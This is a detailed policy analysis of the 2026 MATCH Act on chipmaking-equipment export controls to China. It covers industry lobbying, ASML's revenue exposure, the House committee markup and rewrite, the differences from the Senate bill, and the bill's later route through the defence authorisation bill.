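The best-documented lobbying pushed for a tougher bill. Freifeld's sources called Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, a driving force behind the bill and said its representatives had dealt with lawmakers throughout the drafting. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, held closed-door meetings around March with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Micron argued that without more American action, China would dominate memory chips as it already dominates solar power. The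 Chinese companies CXMT and YMTC are also two of Micron's fastest-growing competitors.

Micron has its headquarters in Idaho, which Senator Risch represents, and is building a very large plant in New York, which Schumer and three of the bill's original House cosponsors represent. These ties may explain some of the bill's support, but they are not evidence that Micron wrote any particular provision. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which lead the memory market, had more mixed interests. Weaker Chinese competitors would help them, but the controls could hurt their plants in China, depending on how officials apply them, according to TrendForce.

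Micron's influence could explain why the substitute still singles out CXMT and YMTC but not Huawei or Hua Hong. Alternatively, Section 5949, the government purchasing law that both versions cite, already named SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, so the drafters may have dropped the other two companies to rely entirely on a list that Congress had approved in 2022.

### Which toolmakers gained from the changes?

American toolmakers wanted the government to hold their Dutch and Japanese competitors to the same rules, but they did not want new limits on what they could still sell. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), the allies' licensing systems had no presumption of denial, even after the allies followed the American controls of October 2022. A Chinese fab that could not buy a tool from Lam could often buy one from Tokyo Electron, so the American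 company lost the sale to its Japanese competitor.

The toolmakers also had reason to protect their remaining sales in China. China has told its chipmakers to buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, a rule that threatens an estimated $18 billion a year in American sales, according to The Next Web.

If American toolmakers shaped the rewrite, the changes should protect their sales without helping their foreign competitors much. Some of them do.

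| Change in the substitute | Effect on American toolmakers | Effect on ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| No guaranteed countrywide limit on cryogenic etch | Lam can keep selling to unrestricted buyers | Tokyo Electron can too |
| Most of 3B993 no longer presumed in | KLA, Lam and Applied Materials keep sales of inspection, etch and deposition tools | Tokyo Electron keeps some similar sales |
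| Cobalt deposition no longer named | Small, because 3B001 still covers most of these tools | Small |
| Hua Hong's older plants dropped | Sales can continue | Sales can continue, except of immersion scanners |
| Huawei's older plants dropped | Small, because Huawei is on the Entity List | More sales may stay legal |
| No policy of denial for servicing | Small at advanced fabs, where they have already stopped work | A chance to keep servicing |
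| Allied deadline moved from day 150 to day 240 | New limits on their own sales come later, but so does a level field | More time to sell under existing rules |
| Immersion DUV limit kept | No product of theirs covered | ASML and Nikon lose sales |

Deleting these tool types suited the American companies well. Lam and Tokyo Electron compete in cryogenic etch, and the April 2 bill would have put them on equal terms by shutting both out of China. The substitute leaves both free to sell to buyers that other rules do not restrict. Micron, which makes flash memory, might have preferred the original provision, but it gave up little because its Chinese competitor YMTC would still face the factory restrictions.

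A rewrite meant only to please Lam and Applied Materials would not have softened the rule on servicing. American companies had already lost that work at advanced Chinese fabs, and a policy of denial would have taken it from their competitors as well. That motive also fails to explain the Huawei change, which mostly helps companies outside the United States. Either the allied companies and governments had some influence of their own, or Baumgartner was removing whatever made the bill hardest to pass.

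Two of the substitute's additions suggest influence from the American companies: the rule of construction against unilateral controls and the limit on the waiver that protects American technology leadership. The call for a "level global playing field" in the substitute's opening statement is not evidence of lobbying after April 2, because the Senate sponsors had used almost the same words in the headline of their first press release. Other edits, such as the removal of the badly drafted clause on research partners, can be explained without lobbying.

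Keeping the immersion limit had a small cost for American toolmakers. A fab that cannot buy another scanner has less reason to buy the etchers and deposition tools that would work alongside it. Over several years, Lam and Applied Materials could lose sales in China even though the limit does not cover their machines.

### What ASML stood to lose

Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue range from 27 percent (CSIS) to 33 percent (Techzine). The higher figure probably excludes revenue from servicing machines. ASML expected the share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. A year earlier, it had expected China to provide around a fifth of its 2025 sales (Fortune, 2024), which proved far too low.

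This time the fall seemed to have begun. China's share of machine sales dropped from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

On April 15, the day before Reuters reported the revision, ASML (2026) raised its sales forecast for the year to between €36 billion and €40 billion. China's expected share, a fifth, would be €7.2 billion to €8 billion, including dry DUV machines and other products that the countrywide limit does not cover. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) later estimated that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk. That is close to ASML's total expected sales in China, so it is best read as an upper limit.

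Analysts' estimates of the damage differed by a factor of about three, largely because they measured different things:

- Bank of America estimated that a full ban on immersion machines and related servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating profit by 16 to 17 percent, before any replacement sales, according to Investing.com's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*
- JPMorgan's analyst expected earnings per share to fall by up to 10 percent, with extra sales elsewhere making up only part of the loss, according to Circlo. Degroof Petercam's analyst put the loss of revenue in single digits.
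- AllMind's *ASML shares fall after proposed U.S. export curbs* gives a loss of about 5 percent of revenue. The calculation assumes that older lithography machines bring in 10 to 15 percent of ASML's sales and that China buys half of them, which works out at 5 to 7.5 percent.

Bank of America's scenario is closest to the April 2 bill, which would have stopped servicing as well as sales. Servicing is unusually profitable, which helps explain why profit would fall further than revenue. Under the substitute, the loss would depend on how many servicing licences officials granted.

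Fouquet said the €4 billion range in ASML's sales forecast allowed for possible outcomes of the export control talks. The finance chief, Roger Dassen, said new controls could push sales towards the bottom of the range, but that other customers might buy the machines China could not. South Korea accounted for 45 percent of machine sales that quarter, and Fouquet expected demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future. Because ASML was raising its forecast that month, it would have been hard to persuade Congress that the ban threatened the company's survival.

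The bill may have helped ASML's sales in the short term. The company had expected immersion revenue to fall in 2026 but later forecast that it would stay almost flat. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, suggested that Chinese customers might be buying early because of the MATCH Act, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026).

Investors reacted only mildly. On April 7, when trading in Amsterdam resumed after Easter, ASML's shares fell as much as 4.7 percent and were down 4.1 percent at midday, according to Circlo. *ASML stock tumbles as US bill threatens China chip tool sales* (Kumar, 2026) reported a fall of 2.6 percent, presumably measured at another time that day. By April 15 the shares were up 40 percent since the start of the year. Any move on April 16 would be weak evidence of how investors saw the revision, because they were still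 absorbing the results from the day before and the limit on ASML's machines had not changed.

The April estimates were about ASML, not the companies that gained most from the deletions. The five big toolmakers got 39 percent of their 2024 revenue from China, which suggests that Lam and Tokyo Electron had a lot to protect. But that figure covers every kind of tool, and cryogenic etchers may be a small part of it.

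### Why the sponsors kept immersion DUV

The sponsors had based their case on tools that China cannot make for itself. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) calls these tools "chokepoint" equipment and gives immersion DUV machines as the example, but does not mention cryogenic etch. Baumgartner could still say the bill did what its sponsors had promised after dropping cryogenic etchers from it, but hardly after dropping immersion DUV machines.

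Brian Mast, the chairman of the committee that would vote on the bill, had already endorsed the same principle. He and Moolenaar led a letter asking the State and Commerce departments to restrict virtually all chipmaking tools except those China can make, SemiWiki reported.

Scanners and etchers look quite different by that test. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese etch and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, though perhaps slower and in short supply, while Chinese lithography is not. CSIS, which opposes the bill, says domestic lithography meets only about 1 percent of China's needs. Cryogenic etchers are a less certain case, because Chinese companies may not yet match this specialised type. Immersion DUV is therefore by far the easiest case for Congress to decide itself, leaving the others to officials.

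Supporters could also point to the ban on EUV machines. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) says the first Trump administration began working with the Netherlands in 2018 to keep these machines out of China. Moolenaar argued that this had set China back at least seven years, and that the United States should now close the gap in controls on the previous generation, immersion DUV machines. The paper adds that AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so limiting China's ability to make them has a longer-lasting effect than limiting the chips it can buy.

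In a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on April 21, Moolenaar cited reports that ASML planned to start shipping the NXT:1965i to China by the end of 2026 (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). He wanted the Dutch to treat it at least as strictly as the more capable NXT:1980i. The NXT:1965i is apparently a version of the NXT:1965Ci, whose overlay error puts it just outside the existing American thresholds.

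The letter helps explain why the drafters removed the overlay condition from the immersion clause. Under that condition, ASML could have sold a slightly less accurate machine in place of the 1980i. If the reported plan was real, removing the condition affects new sales as well as second-hand scanners, so it matters more than ASML's current product list suggests. Moolenaar was asking for diplomacy rather than a change to the bill, but the substitute dated the day before would have done what he wanted.

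The Select Committee on China also published a report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on April 16. It describes how China uses both legal purchases and illegal means to build its own chip industry, and it recommends passing the MATCH Act, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The Reuters story appeared the same day, so the report's publication cannot have persuaded Baumgartner to keep immersion DUV in a draft he had already written, although Moolenaar and his committee had backed the limit before then.

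FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), sent to committee members the day before the vote, argued for putting such limits into law because an administration can bargain away controls that rest on regulation alone. A statute, it said, sets minimum controls that Beijing cannot reopen for negotiation at every summit. It also said that advanced computing still depends on chips and tools that only the United States and its allies can supply.

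Much of the expert support came from people who had campaigned for tighter controls for years. McGuire, whose testimony provides much of the public evidence on servicing, endorsed the bill in the Senate sponsors' release. To show how much China was buying, he noted there that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one. The size of this trade also explains why the two governments were reluctant to stop the sales.

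### Would a ban speed up Chinese machines?

Opponents reply that cutting off scanners would push China to make its own. CSIS argues that the United States should instead export more of the technology China needs, to keep China dependent and preserve Washington's leverage. ASML has come to make a similar argument. By November it had repeatedly called the bill a bad idea that would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which cites Digitimes.

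CNAS answers that the current rules already help China, because Chinese engineers learn from the machines they import and from the foreign staff who service them. Beijing has also pursued a domestic chip industry since at least 2015, with tens of billions of dollars in state funding. In December 2025, months before the MATCH Act existed, it adopted the rule on buying half of all equipment domestically. A ban would therefore add little to an effort already close to full strength.

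The limit would, however, change who buys Chinese scanners. Samsung and SK Hynix have received one-year waivers from the domestic purchasing rule to import DUV machines for their Chinese plants, which shows that Beijing makes exceptions when local products are not good enough. If Chinese-owned fabs could no longer import scanners, they would have to buy Chinese ones, even poor ones. The makers would gain income and experience running their machines in production. That could matter a great deal over ten years but much less over five, because Chinese companies were expected to deliver few scanners in 2026 and 2027.

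The objection is stronger for etch and deposition, where a ban on Lam's tools would immediately send customers to its Chinese competitors. So it was reasonable on the merits to treat scanners more strictly than most other tools, whatever part lobbying played.

CSIS also raised a concern about the supply of memory chips. Memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and forecasters expected data centres to take 70 percent of memory chips that year. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML, so losing its machines and engineers would reduce their output and raise prices further, including for American AI companies. A limit on new scanners would mainly slow the two companies' expansion, while the servicing restrictions, which the substitute softened, could cut their current output. Micron would benefit from higher prices, which is a reason for some caution about its national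 security argument.

### The Trump administration in April

The administration was not asking for new limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had held off new restrictions during a détente with China tied to trade talks. CSIS warned that a new legal mandate could complicate those talks before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for May. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026), published just after the committee vote, predicted objections from the White House as well as industry.

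Even so, the White House had some reason to let Congress act. ChinaTalk suggests that officials could avoid blame for new controls by telling Beijing that the decision was not theirs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had thanked lawmakers for that kind of cover on another law, the COINS Act. This is speculation about the MATCH Act, but the White House could have been reluctant to issue new rules itself without opposing the bill.

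None of the April accounts ties the administration to Baumgartner's rewrite. The closest link is the meeting between Lutnick and Fouquet, which Freifeld mentioned only as background to the lobbying. The substitute gives officials more freedom over servicing and over which tools to add, which would suit a White House that was negotiating with Beijing but would suit the toolmakers just as well.

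## What did the committee decide on April 22?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 to recommend that the full House pass the narrowed bill. Shortly before that vote, members adopted Baumgartner's amendment to his own substitute. The committee's summary does not describe the amendment, so it is unclear what it changed. The April 20 substitute is still the best guide to the rest of the text the committee approved.

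### The two amendments

The committee scheduled the markup for 10 a.m., about 49 hours after the time printed on the substitute (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Markup of Various Measures 4.22.26*, 2026). Members therefore had two days to read the final version of a 22-page text, along with the other measures on the agenda.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists two proposals to change the substitute. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered one and withdrew it. The summary gives no reason, but members sometimes do this to raise a concern or because the bill's sponsor has promised to deal with it later.

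Baumgartner offered the other amendment, and members adopted it by voice vote, in which the chair judges the result by ear and nobody records individual votes. This suggests that the amendment caused little controversy, because any opponents could have asked for a recorded vote. The change could still have been large, since the committee also used a voice vote that day to replace the entire text of another chip bill, H.R. 6058.

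Baumgartner's late amendment may simply have corrected mistakes, but it could just as easily have changed a deadline or a definition. The substitute contains several mistakes. It refers to a list that does not exist. Its clause on allies that weaken their controls tells officials to restore American controls "under subsection (f)(2)", although subsection (f)(3) imposes them. It also requires the annual report to cover "the controls described in subsection (b)(1)", but that subsection describes none.

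Descriptions published after the vote are consistent with the April 20 text but too general to confirm its details. The committee's press release mentions the required reviews of chokepoint controls and Chinese factories. The Select Committee on China said the bill prohibits sales of "the most essential" chipmaking equipment to any country of concern. The phrase "most essential" fits the narrower bill, although "prohibits" overstates a presumption of denial.

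### Who voted against it?

The summary gives vote totals without names. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2025), the printed record of an April 2025 markup, includes individual vote sheets, so a similar record of the 2026 markup could eventually identify the eight opponents.

The vote totals allow an estimate of how the parties split on the MATCH Act. The vote on H.R. 8036, the day's most divisive bill, was 25 to 19, and an amendment to a different bill failed 19 to 25. Those look like party-line votes, with 25 Republicans and 19 Democrats taking part. If so, at least 17 Republicans and 11 Democrats must have supported the MATCH Act, since the vote was 36 to 8. A majority of each party's voting members therefore backed the bill.

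Support in the wider House leaned Republican. The bill began with five cosponsors from each party, but the American Institute of Physics's tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 Republicans and 9 Democrats. These counts are weak evidence about the committee vote, because most House members do not sit on the committee and many supporters of a bill never cosponsor it.

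Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, raised objections that may explain part of the opposition. In the committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*, he did not mention the MATCH Act by name or say how he voted on it. He complained that the committee had not consulted enough experts and companies before advancing some of the more technical measures. He also wanted members to hear public testimony from administration officials, including Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

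The MATCH Act is clearly open to that criticism. A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee had heard McGuire's evidence on servicing in 2025, but McGuire could not speak for BIS. Kessler could have told members whether BIS, which had lost many of its experts, could review the world's chipmaking equipment in 90 days, and how officials would interpret the ambiguous reference to "restricted" SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities. The errors that remained in the substitute suggest that more time would have helped.

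Meeks also argued that Congress should not write "sweeping or overly detailed technological requirements" into law. He said Congress had created BIS to combine the expertise of four government agencies and turn it into specific rules. The substitute improved on the April 2 bill by that standard, because it left decisions about cryogenic etchers and many other tools to officials, but its immersion DUV clause is still extremely detailed.

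Supporters of the bill could answer Meeks with another part of his own statement, in which he described BIS under the Trump administration as "a picture of dysfunction and delays" and blamed its backlog for lost American sales. If the bureau works that badly, it may never issue new controls if the details are left to it. Meeks wanted Congress to repair the bureau and supervise it more closely, while the MATCH Act's sponsors wanted to set minimum controls that did not depend on the bureau acting first. These approaches are compatible, and the committee approved bills for both on the same day.

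### What the bill's supporters said

Brian Mast, the committee chairman, said the bill would limit China's access to "the most critical machines and parts needed to make advanced chips", which fairly describes the substitute. But he exaggerated when he added that China cannot make its own chips without these tools. Chinese fabs already own hundreds of immersion scanners, and the countrywide limit on DUV machines does not cover the dry scanners needed for older chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Baumgartner said he introduced the bill to close "back doors" and protect the supply chains behind weapons and critical infrastructure.

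Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman, made a longer argument, published in his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). He said that Trump's first administration had obtained a signed agreement from the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and that he had taken part in the discussions. He said the Biden administration then asked American companies to give up sales and trusted the allies to follow, but they did not. According to McCaul, the allies' companies now sell China the tools that American companies cannot, and those tools often contain American software and components.

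The 2024 sales figures support McCaul's complaint that allied companies kept selling to restricted Chinese buyers. His contrast between the two administrations is less convincing, because both countries introduced new controls after negotiating with the Biden administration. He also spoke of Tokyo Electron's "most advanced lithography machines", but the company does not make any.

McCaul seems to have been describing the April 2 bill. He said the bill set a 150-day deadline, but the substitute allows 240 days. He also said stopping "the tools and the technicians" would stop China's progress. The substitute requires licences for the technicians' work but no longer directs officials to refuse those licences.

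One possible explanation is that Baumgartner's late amendment restored the 150-day deadline. Another is that McCaul was speaking from notes written before April 20.

McCaul wanted an "ironclad signed agreement" with the allies, but neither version of the bill requires one. Officials must judge whether each country has put matching controls into effect. A government that signed an agreement but delayed its regulations would fail that test. Tightening its own rules could be enough even if it refused to sign anything, which gives the Dutch government a way to comply without formally accepting American authority over its exports.

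None of these statements mentions that Baumgartner had narrowed the bill. Advocates of tighter controls did not publicly abandon it. FDD Action (2026) endorsed the MATCH Act and 14 other export control bills on April 21, the day after the date on the substitute. It had briefed congressional staff on export controls the week before.

### The other measures approved that day

The committee approved all 22 measures it considered, eight of them by 44 to 0. The notice had also listed a measure on space exploration, which does not appear in the summary. Republicans sponsored 15 of the 22. The committee's majority called the session the largest significant export control markup in the history of Congress.

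Bloomberg Law saw the day's votes as a sign that Congress increasingly wanted to restrict China's access to AI technology while the administration was holding back. The MATCH Act vote fits that description, although only two measures drew more opposition: H.R. 8036 and H.R. 6624, a bill on synthetic biology exports that passed 30 to 14.

Several of the others bear on chip equipment or on work with allies:

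- H.R. 6058, from Bill Huizenga, provides for countries to coordinate on supply chains for semiconductor technology. It passed by 44 to 0.
- H.R. 8287, from Greg Stanton, would have the State Department's intelligence bureau report on how well American chip controls on China are working. It passed by 43 to 0.
- H.R. 8284, from McCaul, would enforce a presumption of denial for sensitive technology and turn private BIS letters restricting individual companies into public rules. It passed by 43 to 1.
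- H.R. 8289, from Meeks, would require BIS to review export licence applications within 90 days. It passed by 44 to 0.
- H.R. 4505, from Sydney Kamlager-Dove, would station more American export control officers abroad. It passed by 41 to 3.
- H.R. 8036, from Jim Baird, would let the secretaries of State, Defense or Energy submit proposed rules to the Export Administration Review Board, an interagency body. It passed by 25 to 19.

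Meeks's bill could matter most to ASML, because a 90-day limit would make it harder for officials to halt repairs at Chinese fabs by leaving servicing applications undecided. But officials could still reject applications, and a fab with a broken scanner could still wait three months for an answer.

McCaul's bill would affect the "is informed" letters that BIS has used to restrict companies quickly. BIS can send one company a letter saying that it needs a licence for certain exports, while competitors that have not received a letter continue to sell. McCaul objected that this was unfair. The MATCH substitute uses the same kind of letter to notify allied toolmakers of their obligations, but those letters would accompany controls imposed under the act, so the two bills need not conflict.

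Baird's bill addresses delay inside the government. If the State or Defense Department thought Commerce was too slow to restrict a particular etcher, that department could put its own proposal before the review board. The House could pass Baird's bill with or without the MATCH Act.

### What committee approval means

The vote imposed no obligations on ASML, BIS or any allied government. The 90-day review and the 240-day deadline would begin only if the bill became law.

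The committee ordered the bill "to be Reported in the Nature of a Substitute (Amended)", according to the legislative tracker What The Vote's *MATCH Act* (2026). This means that members authorised the committee to send the bill to the full House with their recommended changes. Filing is a separate step, normally accompanied by a written report and a printed version of the amended text, which would show what Baumgartner's late amendment did.

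Only the House can adopt the new text the committee recommended, so H.R. 8170 officially keeps its April 2 wording until the House acts. This may help explain why the older version continued to circulate after the markup. The House usually adopts a committee's substitute as part of passing the bill.

House leaders decide whether and when to hold a vote. For bills with broad support, they often use suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate, bars separate floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. What The Vote's *Made-in-America Defense Act* shows this route for another Foreign Affairs bill, which the committee approved 48 to 0 and the House passed 395 to 20. The MATCH Act won 82 percent of the committee vote, enough to pass under suspension if the full House voted in the same proportion. Leaders could instead bring it up under a special rule, under which it would need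 only a simple majority.

The Senate would then have to pass the same text. Its own bill, S. 4281, was still close to the April 2 version, so one chamber would have to accept the other's wording or both would have to negotiate a compromise. The president could then sign or veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the committee's vote will not carry over.

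## What happened to the narrowed text after the committee vote?

The narrowed bill stalled as a separate measure. In June, AIP's tracker still showed the April 22 committee vote as the last action on H.R. 8170. Supporters turned to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year and often uses to carry unrelated measures. Baumgartner drafted a slightly narrower version of his substitute as an amendment to the House defence bill, but the House never voted on it. From July, the bill's best chance was in the Senate, where leaders reportedly planned to add a version of the MATCH Act to their own defence bill. Congress was still negotiating in late November, and it was unclear whether the Senate's version was the narrow text or the original.

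### How the Senate bill differs

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 4281, predates the House rewrite and keeps nearly everything that Baumgartner went on to cut.

| Provision | S. 4281 | April 20 substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named tools | Immersion DUV, through-silicon-via deposition and etch, cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition | None, but 3B993.f.1 brings in immersion DUV | Same as substitute |
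| Rest of 3B993 | In, unless officials exempt an item | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Items already under licence | In, including materials and software | In, if the licence rule carries a presumption of denial | Clause dropped |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already restricted | Same as substitute |
| Exports | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
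| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required, no review policy stated | Same as substitute |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Same as substitute |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

The Senate bill also sets a much harder test for releasing a tool from control. The general test in both chambers' texts is based on volume and comparable quality, but only S. 4281 defines those terms. Under its definitions, a country of concern must produce enough to meet 75 percent of current demand from all such countries. Advanced chipmakers elsewhere, such as TSMC or Intel, must also be at least as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

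If Chinese companies made excellent etchers but could supply only 60 percent of that demand, American and allied etchers of the same kind would stay under control. The same would be true if Chinese companies could meet all the demand but TSMC still preferred Lam's machine. Like the April 2 bill, S. 4281 fixes the comparison at the date of enactment.

S. 4281 is milder in a few places. It counts an advanced plant as a covered facility only if the owner or operator is based in a country of concern or has a parent there. A new Samsung plant in China would therefore avoid the near-total ban on supplies, though Samsung still could not equip it with immersion scanners. Under the House substitute, the same plant would face both restrictions. The Senate bill also leaves out the April 2 bill's "ever has been" wording, so SMIC could end the restrictions on a plant by genuinely selling it.

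The Senate bill also sets a more demanding procedure for acting against an ally than the House substitute, which requires only a list of countries that have not complied. For each supplier country, officials must certify either that it has matching controls or that four things are true: it has not adopted them, Washington has exhausted diplomacy, diplomacy has failed, and further delay would materially harm US national security. Only the second certification leads to American controls on that country's exports. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could decline to find that delay would cause such harm. It would then breach its duty to make one of the two certifications, but the bill would not automatically extend the controls.

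Judging countries one by one does have advantages. Under S. 4281, a Japanese engineer would not need an American licence merely because Germany had failed to act, as could happen under the House text. The waiver is also specific to a country, so progress by Japan could not give the Netherlands more time.

The Senate drafters made at least one mistake of their own. To receive a favourable certification, an ally must control "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment" under its jurisdiction, while elsewhere the bill asks allies to control only "covered" equipment. Because the certification requirement omits "covered", the Netherlands would have to restrict even ASML's dry DUV machines throughout China to meet it, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

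### Baumgartner's June amendment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), drafted on June 16, is Baumgartner's proposal to add the MATCH Act to the House defence bill, H.R. 8800, as a new section. The amendment keeps most of the April 20 substitute, including the definition of key factories, with its unclear reference to "restricted" SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities. The immersion clause is unchanged.

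The June amendment narrows the text most clearly by dropping the clause that automatically added tools already under an American or allied presumption of denial. It guarantees coverage only for 3B001, 3B002 and the immersion scanners in 3B993.f.1.

The change may matter little for complete American tools, since the strictest countrywide rules mostly concern equipment in 3B001. Existing licence rules would also stay in force. But the act would no longer stop a later administration from loosening rules on items outside the guaranteed list. And if Japan adopted a presumption of denial for a coating tool, the tool would no longer join the American list automatically. Officials would first have to find that it passed the general test.

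Software and parts lose more coverage because the April 20 clause named them. The June definition covers only equipment and components, so officials could add an important component but not software by itself. Software updates at Chinese fabs would still need a licence as a form of servicing.

Baumgartner also changed the general test. The April 20 substitute compares Chinese tools with the global market leader's product, while the June amendment compares them with "the product sold by the United States and allied supplier countries". Several companies may sell such a product, so if a Chinese etcher matched a weaker Japanese model but not Lam's best, officials could argue that China had caught up and leave that type of etcher off the list. Immersion scanners would stay on the list either way.

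The other two changes do not narrow the controls themselves:

- Officials must consult partners and allies while identifying the tools and factories. Allies gain no veto, but the Dutch government could argue for a shorter list before Washington finished writing it. Consultation might also save time, because the allies would already know what Washington was going to ask of them. It would put more work into a 90-day review that BIS might struggle to complete anyway.
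- Officials may submit several documents to Congress confidentially: the certification that allies have complied, the certification and report supporting a waiver, and the annual report listing tools and factories. The committees that receive them must keep them from the public.

Confidentiality would make lenient enforcement harder to detect. If officials certified that Japan's controls matched American ones, Lam might never see the evidence. Commerce would still have to publish its regulations, but if they identified factories by product instead of by name, a toolmaker might have to work out for itself whether a customer was covered.

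Secrecy could make it easier for the allies to cooperate. The Netherlands and Japan have often restricted Chinese fabs discreetly, and a public American certificate of compliance would give Beijing an obvious reason to retaliate. But the protection is incomplete, because the confidentiality clause does not mention the list of countries that have failed to comply or the report on diplomacy due after 120 days.

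The unexplained amendment that the committee adopted on April 22 probably did not restore the 150-day deadline that McCaul mentioned at the markup, since Baumgartner's June text still proposed 240 days. But Baumgartner may have made some of the June text's other changes on April 22, so they were not necessarily a second round of concessions.

Baumgartner corrected one of the April drafting errors, so the duty to explain and certify omissions from the equipment list now cites the right provision. The clause on restoring controls still has a faulty cross-reference, and the first annual report is still due too early.

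### Why the House never voted on it

The House usually debates the defence bill under a rule that decides which amendments members may offer. The first attempt to adopt this rule failed by 198 to 224 on June 30, according to the legislative tracker LegiList (2026). The vote covered the terms of debate for several measures, so it does not show how much support the MATCH Act has.

The House Rules Committee proposed another rule in July that allowed only the amendments on its list. Baumgartner's only amendment on that list, submission number 169, concerned $5 million for reactive materials that make munitions more lethal. It appears as number 50 in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists what happened to each amendment on the House floor. The MATCH Act does not appear in the Cloakroom's list, including in the large packages of amendments adopted by voice vote.

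The bill's omission was not necessarily a judgement on it, since only 320 of more than 1,300 submissions made the floor list. Subject matter alone does not explain the omission either. The committee allowed amendments on China and chips, including one from Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, to bar the purchase of certain semiconductors made on silicon carbide wafers in China. It also allowed measures well outside ordinary defence policy, such as a renewal of the Defense Production Act. The committee may have preferred to leave a disputed export control bill to later negotiations.

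*House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published by the House Republican Conference and dated July 23, announced the passage of H.R. 8800. The House-passed bill almost certainly does not contain the MATCH Act, because Baumgartner would have had no reason to propose inserting the text if it were already there, and the rule did not allow anyone else to add it on the floor.

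### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defense authorization bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9 and sent it to the full Senate as S. 4784 on June 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The MATCH Act seems to have been added later through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble for the floor, often after negotiating with other committees.

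The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July 15 news report posted on the senator's website, cited multiple unnamed sources as saying that the package would include the MATCH Act. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which gives Congress a say over exports of AI chips, and the Chip Security Act, which requires companies to track AI chips abroad. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had led the effort to put the measures into the defence bill. The report described their inclusion as a sign of broad support among senior senators.

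The report's one-sentence description of the MATCH Act, that it would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, fits every version of the bill, so it is unclear which one the senators chose. They could have used S. 4281 unchanged, borrowed the narrower House text or written a third version. They did shorten the AI Overwatch Act's ban on sales of the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. That makes changes to the MATCH Act plausible but does not show that there were any.

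The Senate also struggled to begin debate. On July 14, Democrats voted against taking up the defence bill because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. According to *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, an update from the trade association ASA after the House vote, the Senate would take up its version in the autumn, and a vote on a compromise between the chambers was not expected until after the November elections.

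The administration had not publicly given its views by mid-July, but by late August the White House had come out against the three chip measures, according to Semafor. Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, responded with a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to keep the measures in the final defence bill. In its summary of the letter, American Compass described the provisions as "already reportedly contained" in the Senate manager's amendment. The word "reportedly" suggests that even organised supporters were relying on press accounts of the package's contents.

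President Trump could veto a separate MATCH Act with little political damage, but to stop one inside the defence bill he would have to veto the whole bill. The White House therefore has good reason to press negotiators to remove or soften it before the final votes. The negotiators can keep, rewrite or drop a provision that only one chamber proposed. If they keep the MATCH Act, their wording would replace both the House and Senate versions.

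### The state of the negotiations

On October 6, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the House and Senate as working to reconcile their versions. The letter, addressed to the four leaders of the two armed services committees, cited S. 4784 for some Senate provisions and the manager's amendment for one on retail crime. The Chamber was evidently treating the manager's amendment as part of the Senate's negotiating position, but that does not establish that the Senate had adopted it.

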